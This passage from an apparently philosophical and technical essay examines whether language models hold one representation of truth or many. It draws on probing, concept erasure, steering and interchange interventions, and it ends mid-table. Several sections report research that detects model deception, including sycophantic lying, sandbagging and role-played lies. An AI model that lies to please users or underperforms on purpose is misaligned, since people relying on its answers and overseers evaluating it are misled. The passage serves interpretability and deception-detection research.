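Even if we count capacities by mechanism, we still have to decide when two mechanisms are of the same kind and where each one ends. Craver (2009), in *Mechanisms and natural kinds*, argues that both decisions always depend partly on convention. He is criticizing Richard Boyd's theory that a natural kind is a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because of some mechanism. Onishi and Serpico (2021), in *Homeostatic Property Cluster Theory without Homeostatic Mechanisms*, explain that under Boyd's theory we should split schizophrenia into two disorders if two kinds of mechanism turned out to underlie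 it, and merge major and minor depression if a single kind underlay both.

No two mechanisms are alike in every detail, so a detailed enough description makes each one its own kind, while an abstract enough description hides real differences. Counting only the differences that affect what a mechanism does doesn't solve this, because any difference we can detect has some effect. To dismiss an effect as too small to matter, we have to decide what matters to us.

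Deciding where a mechanism begins and ends raises a similar problem, because which parts belong to it depends on the phenomenon being explained. Consider a model that marks "Berlin is the capital of France" as false. The layers that recognise the word "Berlin" belong to the mechanism if we want to explain why the model confuses cities with similar names, but they may not if we want to explain why it prints "false" once it has identified the city correctly.

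Counting mechanisms by their history may also give a different number from counting them by how they work now. People can catch HIV in several ways and develop the same cluster of symptoms, while syphilis can produce quite different clusters in different patients. Muhammad Ali Khalidi has proposed replacing mechanisms with causal graphs, in which dots stand for properties and arrows for causes, and treating highly connected dots as kinds. Onishi and Serpico reply that the same difficulty arises in choosing how to draw the graph. If Q1 produces an effect when it occurs with either Q2 or Q3, one can draw a single dot for "Q1 with Q2 or Q3", or one dot for "Q1 with Q2" and another for "Q1 with Q3", so the same causal facts can give different numbers of kinds.

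Francken, Slors and Craver (2022) point out in *Cognitive ontology and the search for neural mechanisms* that these problems depend on each other. Scientists often check whether two tasks draw on the same capacity by seeing whether the tasks engage the same mechanism. But to identify the mechanism, they need to know which capacity they are trying to explain. Francken and colleagues call this a "cycle of kinds" and expect scientists to revise their categories by going through it repeatedly.

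Perhaps the best reply for a realist, someone who thinks that kinds exist independently of our classifications, is that the world still rules out most ways of grouping things. De Canson's main example, in *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters*, is multiple sclerosis, in which immune cells damage myelin, the sheath around nerve fibres. In one form the body repairs some of the damage between attacks, and in another it never does. Doctors treat these as one disease or two, depending on whether the difference matters for what they are doing. But however we describe the diseases, no mechanism underlies multiple sclerosis and heart disease and nothing else. So we can choose a broader or narrower grouping to suit our interests, but only if its members share a mechanism.

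I think this reply succeeds against the idea that anything goes.

It also carries over to networks. Whether to call h1 and h2 in network P one mechanism or two is partly a matter of convention, but the effect of ablating h1 is not. The reply is weaker when two ways of grouping cut across each other instead of one fitting inside the other. For example, smoking can cause both lung cancer and heart disease, so grouping illnesses by historical cause cuts across grouping them by the process under way in the body. De Canson groups them by the process because it explains the symptoms, the prognosis and the response to treatment. That is a good reason, but it depends on the purpose of medicine.

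### One kind of concept or several

Psychologists have had a similar dispute about concepts. Someone's concept of a dog might be a prototype (a summary of what dogs are typically like), a set of exemplars (memories of particular dogs) or a small theory of why dogs are as they are. *Splitting Concepts* gives two arguments that concepts divide into different kinds. One is that we need different kinds of mental representation, which people process independently, to explain different sets of phenomena. The other is that we also need them to explain how people respond to different kinds of category. The paper leaves open whether either argument is sound, as a question for future work. Machery went further in *Doing without Concepts* (2009), arguing that psychologists should give up the notion of a concept.

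One can accept that the representations differ and still keep the notion of a concept. On this view, "concept" names the functional role of storing what a person knows about a category and making it available for sorting, inference and planning. Prototypes, exemplars and theories could all fill that role, just as different drugs can all cause sleep. Treating concepts as one kind is justified if successful models of thinking require it. The two sides could therefore agree about every mechanism and still disagree about whether concepts are one kind, so further experiments might not end the dispute.

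### Uniformity as a standard for belief

With language models, the same issue arises over belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards for calling an internal representation belief-like, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: the answers that researchers read from the representation are mostly right on questions where they expect the model to know the truth.
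- Coherence: those answers are consistent with one another, survive rewording, and extend to combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".
- Uniformity: the representation of truth is the same across subjects, and the same method of reading it works for all of them.
- Use: the model draws on the representation, in a way that suits a belief, to determine its output.

A representation of truth that worked for the sizes of numbers but not for the locations of cities would fail the uniformity criterion. A model could have anything from a single direction at some layer that represents truth for every sentence to no consistent direction even within a narrow subject. Herrmann and Levinstein expect real models to fall somewhere in between.

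To illustrate the cases in between, suppose the activation consists of two numbers, t(1, 0) for geography and t(cos θ, sin θ) for ethics, where t is +1 or −1 as before and θ is the angle between the two directions. A probe that reads the first number gets t for geography and t cos θ for ethics. The ethics signal is as strong as the geography signal at 0°, half as strong at 60°, and absent at 90°. At 180° the probe gets every ethical judgement backwards. Herrmann and Levinstein explicitly count a direction that flips with the subject as a different method of reading, even though the model stores truth along the same dimension.

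In network P, the 90° case, the directions for truth are at right angles, which Herrmann and Levinstein treat as a sign of low uniformity. But one method of reading, the sum h1 + h2, works for both subjects. Network P fails the first half of the standard and passes the second. Passing the second half therefore doesn't prove that a model has only one vehicle.

Uniformity matters to Herrmann and Levinstein mainly because, if the representation is the same everywhere, researchers can test it on questions they can answer and then use it on questions they can't. They call the requirement pragmatic, and say that what counts as highly uniform depends on the methods available. If researchers had a good theory of where a model represents whether each kind of sentence is true, a method that looked in different layers for different sentences could qualify. They also allow that a model might track truth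 piecemeal, in which case it would have beliefs in some sense but no single belief-like representation.

### Fragmented belief

Some philosophers think that human belief is piecemeal in another way. In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), David Lewis recalled once believing that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the railway nearby ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He held that his beliefs had been divided into fragments that guided him in different situations, and that no one fragment contained all three. Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo, in *Fragmentation and Information Access*, argue that we can't predict what people will do from a list of the information they have, because we also need to know which information is available to them for which purposes. For example, someone may fail to think of an English word that ends in "mt" but recognise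 "dreamt" immediately.

On these accounts, one mind can hold beliefs that don't fit together or that it can't always reach. This conflicts more with coherence than with uniformity. Herrmann and Levinstein want coherence partly so that we can treat a model as viewing the world in roughly one way, and Lewis, by his own account, did not view Princeton in one way. Fragmentation concerns what a mind believes and when it can use those beliefs, whereas uniformity concerns how they are represented. Network P has two vehicles but is never inconsistent, and a model with a single direction for truth could still mark a claim as true under one wording and false under another. We therefore can't tell from the number of vehicles whether a model's beliefs are fragmented.

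### Choosing what to count

We can count capacities by mechanism, by functional role or relative to a purpose. A person with healthy kidneys has two filtering mechanisms and one filtering capacity. A doctor who wants to know how well the patient clears waste from the blood needs only the total, but a surgeon who is about to remove a kidney needs to know there is another. *How to build a cognitive ontology* (Francken, 2025) proposes a practical method for sorting human capacities. The method starts from tasks and weighs several criteria to find the best way to organise behaviour. The resulting concepts are finer-grained than the usual ones and depend on context.

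The right count for a network can likewise differ from the number of its vehicles. S has one vehicle, but an engineer who can change only the connections from its inputs has to make two repairs. A count that depends on a purpose can still be wrong. For example, a surgeon who assumes a patient has two kidneys is wrong if the patient has only one.

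## Testing with probes, and the case of truth

Most studies of whether a language model has one representation of truth start by training a probe, a small classifier, on the model's activations. Researchers run the model on many statements, save the activation h for each, and label it y = +1 if the statement is true and y = −1 if it is false. A linear probe gives each activation the score θ·h + b, where θ is a list of weights, one for each entry in h, and b is a constant. The probe classifies a statement as true if its score is positive. θ also defines a direction in activation space, which researchers call a truth direction if the probe works.

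The most common way to train a probe is logistic regression, which Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, write as a search for the θ and b that make this quantity as small as possible:

average of log(1 + e^(−y(θ·h + b))) + (λ/2)‖θ‖²

The first part penalises wrong scores. For a true statement, the penalty is about 0.05 for a score of 3 and about 3.05 for a score of −3. The second part penalises large weights by an amount that depends on λ, so the probe gives no weight to entries that don't improve the fit.

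Researchers usually grade a probe by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. Suppose three true statements score 5, 4 and 2, and two false ones score 3 and 1. The true statement scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect probe gets 1, guessing gets 0.5, and a probe that ranks everything backwards gets 0. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, a high value doesn't guarantee that a probe will detect lies well at a chosen threshold. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, trained a lie detector that had an AUROC of 0.936 on one dataset but caught none of the dataset's 139 lies at a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary answers.

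A probe with thousands of weights might find a pattern even in a network that has learned nothing. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by replacing the trained weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random ones. On statements about animals, four kinds of probe scored between 0.50 and 0.58 with the random weights and 1.0 with the trained ones. The probes were therefore detecting something the model had learned in training, although it could be something that only correlates with truth.

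### Probing S and P

Network S carries t in h1 in both contexts, while P carries it in h1 in context A and in h2 in context B. A probe trained only on A reads h1 in both networks, so in P it scores every activation from B as 0 and all the comparisons are ties. A joint probe, trained on both contexts at once, can use the weights (1, 1) in either network.

| Probe | AUROC in A, both networks | AUROC in B, network S | AUROC in B, network P |
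|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on A, weights (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Joint, weights (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first row shows that a probe can fail to transfer even when a general direction exists. Ying and colleagues use this point to criticize earlier work on truth, which treated failed transfer as evidence that no general direction exists. The second row shows that one probe can work for two separate vehicles.

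The failure in P also depends partly on how the probe was trained. In context A, h2 is always 0, so the second weight doesn't affect the fit, and only the penalty on large weights sets it to 0. Without the penalty, (1, 1) and (1, −1) would fit context A equally well, but in B (1, 1) would get every case right and (1, −1) would get every case wrong.

Successful transfer is ambiguous too. A network M (for "mixed") could have an activation with three entries, h1, h2 and h3, equal to (t, t, 0) in context A and (t, 0, t) in context B. A probe trained in context A gives h1 and h2 equal weight, and it still orders examples perfectly in context B because h1 equals t there as well. Yet M also has a separate vehicle for each context, h2 in A and h3 in B.

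Both problems occur in practice. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on role-played deception and tested it on sandbagging, which is deliberately doing badly at a task. The probe scored 0.606, but this rose to 0.832 when they restricted it to about 14 of the 100 directions along which the role-play activations varied most. They fitted the weights on role-play alone but used labelled sandbagging examples to choose the directions, so they couldn't have found the better probe without those examples. In a network like P, no choice of directions would have helped, because the activations in A don't vary along the direction that matters in B. The result suggests that the two kinds of deception share some signal that the first probe missed.

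*Rift* (2026) trained probes to tell lies from honest answers about geography, science or history, and the probes transferred perfectly between every pair of subjects. This result may overstate how much the representation of lying is shared across subjects. There were only 12 facts per subject, and the paper acknowledges that the probes may have learned the surface structure of the answers.

### One truth direction or many

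The idea that language models have a general truth direction dates from about 2023. According to Azizian and colleagues, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained classifiers on statements about several subjects and found that the classifiers also worked on statements about a new subject. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then reported that a linear classifier was enough, and popularised the phrase "geometry of truth". *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) cites Marks and Tegmark for the claim that truth directions generalise across topics and sentence structures, but Azizian and colleagues list the same Marks and Tegmark paper among those with generally negative results.

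Negation was the first serious problem. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that Azaria and Mitchell's probes, when trained on statements such as "Paris is in France", did much worse on negated ones such as "Paris is not in Australia". To explain this, Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler proposed in 2024 that truth varies in a plane, with one direction that tracks truth in every sentence and another along which true and false swap sides when the sentence is negated.

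A small calculation shows how this could happen. Let the activation be (at, bpt), where t is +1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, p is +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one, and a and b are the strengths of the general signal and the signal that flips under negation. A probe trained on affirmative sentences has weights proportional to (a, b), so it gives a negated sentence a score proportional to t(a² − b²). The probe transfers if the general signal is stronger, performs at chance if the two are equal, and misclassifies every negated sentence if the flipping signal is stronger.

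Poulis and colleagues found what looks like this progression within a single model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. At layer 7, the flipping direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variation and the general direction about 10%. Probes trained on affirmative sentences at layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each direction explained about a third of the variation. By the middle layers, the general direction was stronger and the probes transferred well. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the plane reflects a stage in the model's processing. If so, the number of truth representations found depends on the layer, just as P has two vehicles at its hidden layer and one at its output.

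Azizian and colleagues made the strongest case for several directions. They asked models questions from seven datasets, covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and arithmetic, and trained a probe on each dataset to predict whether the model's own answer was correct. In Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, the probes mostly transferred only between similar datasets. The cosine between two probes' directions, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles, was below 0.5 for most pairs. It was above 0.7 for the general-knowledge sets TriviaQA and NQ, where transfer was good. Azizian and colleagues also trained sparse probes, whose training penalty sets many weights to exactly zero. Most pairs of these probes overlapped in less than 15% of the entries they used.

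Training on more varied data did not solve the problem. Probes trained on six of the datasets did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe trained on it directly. A more complex system with 16 small networks did substantially worse too. Azizian and colleagues also could not build a good probe for one dataset from a weighted sum of the other six datasets' directions, even with the best weights. They conclude that models probably have several geometries of truth, which are "irreconcilable and highly task-dependent".

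That conclusion goes further than the evidence in two ways. First, many of these pairs may have something in common, because a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60°, while two random directions in Qwen's 3,584 dimensions would usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of 0. Second, when Azizian and colleagues trained one probe on all seven datasets, it did only slightly worse than the seven separate probes and about as well as the sum of those probes. They take the match with the sum as a sign that the directions are at right angles, because overlapping ones would interfere, but in S the two separate probes are both (1, 0), and their sum, (2, 0), also works perfectly.

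The labels also mean different things, because Azizian and colleagues label the model's own answers as right or wrong, while Bao and colleagues label statements that researchers wrote. A model that gives a wrong answer may have no information that the answer is wrong, so a probe for correct answers may be detecting something closer to confidence. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) also studied errors in models' own output and found that none of the detectors it tested beat chance on unfamiliar data.

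Bao and colleagues had better results with written statements. They trained probes on affirmative sentences about six topics, including cities, chemical symbols and Spanish vocabulary, and tested them on negated sentences about the same topics. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B, but worked on four in Llama-3.1-8B and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They infer that more capable models represent truth more consistently. But they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, which is a weak standard because 0.5 is chance. Their choice of layer may also have mattered, since they read Llama-3.1-8B at layer 12, about where Poulis and colleagues found the two signals evenly matched in the instruction-trained version.

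The transfer to other logical forms was more impressive. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on simple statements also worked when two statements were joined by "and" or "or", although "or" was harder for some topics. They also did better on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, than probes trained on MMLU itself. Bao and colleagues used one of these probes to filter the model's answers to trivia questions. The probe accepted four-fifths of the answers, and 64% of those were right, compared with 55% of all the answers.

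Part of the disagreement comes from the difficulty of the tasks. Poulis and colleagues found that a probe trained on sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" had a mean AUROC of 0.96 on simple statements about where cities are, including negated ones and pairs joined by "and". But a probe trained on counting statements about two cities, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille", scored only 0.57 on statements about five cities. A probe trained on five-city statements scored 0.82, so the model's activations did contain the information. The two-city statements can be checked without counting, by asking whether both cities are in France, but most of the five-city ones can't. A probe can therefore transfer less well between two kinds of statement about the same subject than between arithmetic and geography.

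Adding an instruction to the prompt can also change the truth directions. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before simple statements about cities, the directions became almost perpendicular to those for the statements alone. The longer counting statements also contain more words, so they can't rule out that length caused some of the failures. They also tested no model with more than about 9 billion weights.

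### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying and colleagues tried to reconcile these results with what they call the truthfulness spectrum hypothesis. It holds that a model has truth directions at every level of generality, from some that work in every domain to others that work in only one. They built datasets for five kinds of truth:

- definitional, such as "A triangle has three sides";
- empirical, such as the temperature at which water boils;
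- logical, such as the rule that if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C;
- fictional, such as who carried the Ring in Tolkien's story;
- ethical, where the model judges whether a described action is wrong.

The false versions were varied, so that a probe couldn't succeed just by looking for "not".

Ying and colleagues added two datasets of lies. For sycophantic lying, they first asked the model science and mathematics questions to find its own answers. They then asked again in the voice of an expert, such as a professor at Stanford, who favoured a different answer. If the model switched to the expert's answer, they counted this as a lie. For comparison, they used the same question and biography but had the expert favour the model's original answer, which the model kept. For the expectation-inverted set, they used ordinary true and false statements but told the model to pretend to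 be dishonest. A true statement then goes against what the user expects, so they labelled it as the lie.

In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, every probe scored above 0.95 on its own domain, and the probes for the five kinds of truth worked well on one another's domains. These truth probes scored about 0.55 on both sets of lies, barely better than guessing, but did better on three existing tests of deception, which involve insider trading, sandbagging and role-play. A probe trained on all the domains together did about as well on each domain as the best single-domain probe.

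This joint success shows that a general direction exists, but as P shows, such a direction may be only a sum of separate ones. It also doesn't track literal truth. The expectation-inverted labels are reversed, so a probe that tracked literal truth and scored close to 1 on ordinary facts would score close to 0 on the expectation-inverted set. A single direction that does well on both must track something else, perhaps whether a statement fits what the user asked for. The probe trained only on the expectation-inverted set scored about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth, as expected if it partly tracked literal truth with the sign reversed.

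Evidence on joint training from Al Zami and colleagues is less encouraging. They built lie-detecting directions from ten families of role-play questions. Pooling all ten gave a mean AUROC of 0.881, lower than the 0.911 from the best single family. Their families differ in the questions that a model answers in character, not in the kind of truth, so the result limits how far Ying and colleagues' finding extends but does not contradict it.

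Ying and colleagues also compared base models, which have learned only to predict text, with chat models, which developers make by training base models further to answer users. Probes trained on the four kinds of truth other than ethical truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the 70B base model, but only 0.62 in the chat model. In the 8B model, the AUROC fell from 0.74 to 0.59. The later training seems to have moved sycophantic lying further from other falsehoods in activation space. Ying and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic, but they observed only that the two changes occur together. In two Qwen models, the shift appeared only when the researchers used a much stronger penalty on large weights.

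### When perpendicular probes agree

Ying and colleagues argue that the ordinary cosine is a poor way to compare probes. A model's activations vary a lot along a few directions and very little along most others. In their data, fewer than 100 of the 8,192 dimensions mattered much. Weights on the remaining dimensions have almost no effect on a probe's scores but count fully in the cosine, so two probes can look unrelated even when they give nearly the same scores.

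Their alternative is the Mahalanobis cosine similarity:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / (√(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A) · √(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B))

Here w_A and w_B are the two probes' weights, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, a table of how much each entry varies and how much each pair of entries varies together. Replacing Σ with the identity matrix, which treats all dimensions alike, gives the ordinary cosine between w_A and w_B.

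Suppose w_A = (1, 1) and w_B = (1, −1). Their dot product is 1·1 + 1·(−1) = 0, so their ordinary cosine is 0 and they are at right angles. Suppose also that the first entry of the activation has a variance of 100, the second has a variance of 1, and the two vary independently. The numerator of the Mahalanobis cosine is then 100·1·1 + 1·1·(−1) = 99. Each square root in the denominator is √(100 + 1), so the denominator is 101 and the Mahalanobis cosine is 99/101, or about 0.98. The two probes give almost the same scores because nearly all of the variation in those scores comes from the first entry, which both probes weight equally.

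Across pairs of datasets, a straight-line fit on the Mahalanobis cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer (an R² of 0.98), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Al Zami and colleagues also found that the Mahalanobis version did better on their lie-detecting directions, though by a smaller margin, with an R² of 0.67 against 0.41.

The Mahalanobis cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, which helps explain the close fit. If one probe was trained on that data and is nearly perfect, the other is accurate to roughly the extent that it agrees with the first. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) derives the relationship for scores that follow a bell curve, with equal numbers of true and false examples. Let s be the gap between the average scores of true and false statements, divided by the standard deviation within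 each group. The AUROC is then Φ(s/√2), where Φ is the cumulative bell curve, and the Mahalanobis cosine approaches s/√(4 + s²) as the reference probe improves.

| s | AUROC | Mahalanobis cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.83 |

AUROC increases almost linearly with the cosine. This relation no longer holds when true and false examples are unequal in number or when the reference direction is just the difference between their averages.

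Researchers can't use this to predict transfer to a domain for which they have no labels, since they need labels to train the second probe. But it does make perpendicular directions weaker evidence of separate representations. Some of the low cosines that Azizian and colleagues and Poulis and colleagues report may come from dimensions that hardly vary. Those dimensions can't explain the failed transfers, which both groups measured directly.

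### Removing truth from the activations

If a model has truth directions of different generality, removing the general ones should expose the specific ones. Ying and colleagues did this with iterative nullspace projection, a method that finds a direction, deletes it and looks for another:

1. Train a probe for truth and rescale its weights into a direction v of length 1.
2. Replace every activation h with h − (h·v)v, which removes the part of h that lies along v.
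3. Train a new probe on what remains, and repeat.

Each new direction is at right angles to all the earlier ones, because the activations no longer have any component along those. The name comes from the null space of a probe, which is the set of activations for which the probe's weighted sum is 0. Step 2 moves every activation into that set.

This method can distinguish S from P, which a joint probe alone cannot do. In P, the joint direction is (1, 1)/√2, and removing it turns (t, 0) into (t/2, −t/2) and (0, t) into (−t/2, t/2). After this, no single probe can work in both contexts, but a separate probe for each context still works perfectly. In S, training with a penalty gives the joint direction (1, 0), and removing it leaves nothing for any probe to detect.

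Ying and colleagues introduce a stratified version with two stages. In the first, they trained repeatedly on all domains together to extract and remove general directions, then removed directions shared by smaller groups, such as definitional, empirical and fictional truth. In the second, they ran the same procedure on each domain separately, using what was left. The paper's text and captions disagree about how many directions they removed at each step.

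The first general direction classified statements in every domain with accuracy ranging from 85% for logical truth to 100% for insider trading. The next few general directions were also accurate in every domain. After these were removed, the directions from the second stage still had high accuracy on their own domain, but most had close to 50% accuracy on the others. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct therefore has both general and domain-specific directions, at least in the sense that a linear probe can find them.

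Ying and colleagues used LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) for the directions in between. LEACE calculates in one step how to change the activations so that no linear probe can read a given property from them, whereas nullspace projection requires repeated training. They erased one kind of truth at a time, then trained new probes on every domain.

Erasing truth in context A affects context B differently in each of the three toy networks. In S, it removes h1, which also erases truth in B. In P, it leaves B unchanged. In M, it removes the direction (1, 1, 0), which changes the activation in B from (t, 0, t) to (t/2, −t/2, t). A new probe can still read t from this activation, so B still represents truth, although it has lost some of what it shared with A.

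In Llama, the accuracy of probes for the erased kind of truth fell to chance, while new probes for the other kinds were still perfectly accurate on their own domains. This rules out a network like S, in which all kinds of truth depend on one vehicle. A network like P doesn't fit either, because the original probes transferred well between the five kinds. A network like M, in which some signals are shared and others are not, fits better. The new probes also stopped transferring to some domains but not others, depending on both the domain erased and the domain used for training.

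Ying and colleagues summarised this pattern by fitting a model in which any group of domains can have its own shared subspace. In the best fit, subspaces used by three to six domains had the largest share, and neither a subspace shared by all domains nor subspaces used by only one had a large role. But there are many more possible groups than domains, so other divisions may fit nearly as well.

Another weakness in the evidence for domain-specific directions is that a probe may detect an incidental difference between true and false statements rather than their truth. If the false statements about fiction happened to contain more surnames than the true ones, a probe could tell them apart by the surnames. Like a domain-specific truth direction, the surname direction would still work after the other truth directions were erased, and would be useless in other domains. Ying and colleagues filtered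 their statements by hand, but they acknowledge that using a language model to write most of them may have introduced such differences.

### Steering along truth directions

A probe shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it. Ying and colleagues tested this in Llama-8B by steering, using 1,024 factual questions from a set called SimpleQA Verified. They paired each correct answer a⁺ with a wrong answer a⁻ of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured how strongly the model preferred the correct one:

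diff = log P(a⁺ | question) − log P(a⁻ | question)

They then added a truth direction at layer 15 and recorded the change in this difference. A positive change means the model became better at telling the correct answer from the wrong one.

The domain-specific directions produced an average change of +0.05, and the general direction produced −0.07. These are differences between logarithms, so the ratio of the correct answer's probability to the wrong answer's rose by about 5% in the first case and fell by about 7% in the second. The effects were largest, at about +0.10 and −0.11, on questions where the model already strongly favoured the correct answer. Where it favoured the wrong one, steering did very little. The domain-specific directions that helped mainly made the wrong answer less likely, while the general direction made both answers more likely but raised the wrong one's probability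 more.

Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a sum of specific ones, and that only the specific ones affect the output. But a direction can be a sum and still be useful for steering. In P, adding to the activation along (1, 1) changes the output in both contexts, and by more than an equally large step along h1 does. The sum can do harm only if some of its parts push the answers the wrong way. The direction specific to sycophancy may be one such part, since it hurt performance even more than the general direction did.

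The choice of questions also favoured the specific directions, because most of those directions came from datasets of facts and SimpleQA tests only facts. A general direction might matter more when a model judges an action or decides whether to agree with a user, but the experiment did not test this. The effects it found were too small to reliably turn wrong answers into right ones, so they are weak evidence about which truth directions the model uses when it answers.

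## Testing by intervention inside the network

A probe can read a property that the network never uses. Suppose network P had a third number, h3, which always equalled t but had an output weight of 0. A probe on h3 would read t perfectly in both contexts, and someone who relied on the probe would conclude that P has one shared representation of truth, even though changing h3 would not affect the output.

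Real networks probably contain a lot of unused information. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) argues that in practice a network's layers lose almost nothing about the input. If so, a flexible enough probe could work out from the activation anything that can be worked out from the text, whether or not the later layers do the same. Interventions avoid this problem because researchers change the activation and measure the effect on the output.

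### Removing a direction

S keeps t in h1 throughout, while P moves it to h2 in context B, and both output h1 + h2. The table shows their outputs after someone removes the part of the activation that lies along one direction.

| Direction removed | S in A | S in B | P in A | P in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | t |
| (0, 1) | t | t | t | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, −1) | t | t | t | t |

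Removing the direction (1, 0) is the same as ablating h1, which distinguishes the networks. Removing (1, 1) can't distinguish them, because it destroys the output everywhere. A probe for each context can still read t from what remains, but the two entries now add up to 0.

The output disappears because it depends only on the activation's component along (1, 1). A network like these has such a direction however many vehicles feed into it. If removing one direction ends a capability in every context, the contexts share a route to the output, but they may not share a vehicle. Removing (1, −1) is misleading in the opposite way, since it changes every activation but no output. What an ablation can show therefore depends on which direction is removed. In P, a researcher who looked for the direction using examples from A would probably remove (1, 0) and find that B survives, while one who used examples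 from both contexts would probably remove (1, 1) and lose both.

### Swapping values between inputs

Ablation also reveals little about what the removed part was doing, because many kinds of damage can stop a network from giving the right answer. An interchange intervention tests a more specific hypothesis. Researchers run the network on a donor input and save part of the activation. They then run it on the original input, replace the corresponding part with the saved one, and check whether the output is what their hypothesis predicts.

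Suppose the original comes from context A with t = +1, and the donor comes from context B with t = −1. Swapping h1 makes S output −1, as expected if the two contexts share a vehicle, but makes P output 0, because the donor's h1 is 0. Swapping the whole activation makes both networks output −1, so it can't distinguish them.

In a real network, the variable of interest may be spread over hundreds of entries, so researchers first have to find the part to swap. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns it from examples. One of the test tasks gives a network four items and asks whether "the first two match" has the same truth value as "the last two match". DAS then works as follows:

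1. Write the hypothesis as a small algorithm with named variables. Here v1 is whether the first two items match, and v2 is whether the last two do.
2. Choose a layer, and decide how many dimensions to give each variable.
3. Rotate the activation h into new coordinates, z = Wh. Assign one block of coordinates to v1, another to v2 and the rest to neither.
4. Choose an original and a donor, and use the algorithm to work out the answer if v1 took the donor's value. If the original is (a, a, b, b) and the donor is (c, d, e, e), v1 becomes false while v2 stays true, so the answer should be "no".
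5. Replace the v1 block in the network with the donor's, rotate back and run the remaining layers.
6. Adjust W, but not the network's own weights, to make the expected answer more likely. Repeat over many pairs.
7. On new pairs, count how often the network gives the expected answer. This is the interchange intervention accuracy.

If the columns of R are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the chosen subspace, the swap in step 5 is

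h_new = h_original + RRᵀ(h_donor − h_original)

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the coordinates that belong to no variable as activity that doesn't affect behaviour, like the direction (1, −1) in the toy networks. Choosing the number of dimensions in step 2 originally required a manual search. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) replaced the search with a learned mask that gives each coordinate a value between 0 and 1.

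According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), perfect accuracy for every variable means that every possible intervention has the same effect in the network as in the algorithm. A variable's representation may still be divisible into smaller ones. *Finding Alignments* reports perfect results for both equality and lexical entailment, a relation of meaning between words such as "dog" and "animal". Closer study showed that the entailment representation could be divided into representations of the individual words, while the equality representation could not be divided in this way.

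DAS can also find different subspaces that fit equally well. Suppose we train it on P with examples from context A only. Swapping h1 gives the right answer, but so does swapping the part along the diagonal (1, 1). With an original of (1, 0) and a donor of (−1, 0), the diagonal swap produces (0, −1), which adds up to −1 as required but puts the −1 into h2, which P never uses in context A. In context B, swapping along the diagonal still works and swapping h1 does nothing. So whether a subspace learned in A transfers to B depends on which of the two DAS finds.

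### A shared index for pictures, beliefs and times

A cup may be blue in reality, green in a painting and red in Alice's belief. Formal semantics, which uses logic to study meaning, treats pictures, beliefs, times and hypotheticals separately because they permit different inferences. Gilles Fauconnier's theory handles all four with one operation, in which a speaker opens a "mental space" and assigns values within it. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) tested which account fits language models better.

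A typical input was "In reality, the cup is blue. In the painting, the cup is green", followed by a short sentence ending in "cup". Steele and colleagues propose that the model keeps the colours in one place, the value slot, and that a separate signal, the space index, selects which space's colour the model outputs. They used DAS to find a subspace where an intervention would switch the output to the other space's colour. In one run on Qwen2.5-3B, intervening on a single learned dimension switched the output on 88% of new items, two dimensions on 97% and four on all of them. A random dimension did so on 58%, so only the difference from that baseline counts as evidence. One learned dimension was enough in Pythia-2.8b and Falcon3-3B.

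To test for sharing, they trained an eight-dimensional subspace on one kind of space, such as hypotheticals, and applied it unchanged to the others. The transfer index compares its success on the other kinds with two reference rates:

transfer index = (rate on other kinds − rate for a random subspace) / (rate on its own kind − rate for a random subspace)

An index of 0 means the learned subspace does no better than a random one on other kinds, and 1 means it works as well on other kinds as on its own. For example, rates of 0.83 on other kinds, 1.00 on its own kind and 0.37 for a random subspace give an index of (0.83 − 0.37)/(1.00 − 0.37), or 0.73. In all three models, the rate on a subspace's own kind was 1.00.

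| Model | Average transfer index | Range over three runs | Rate on other kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
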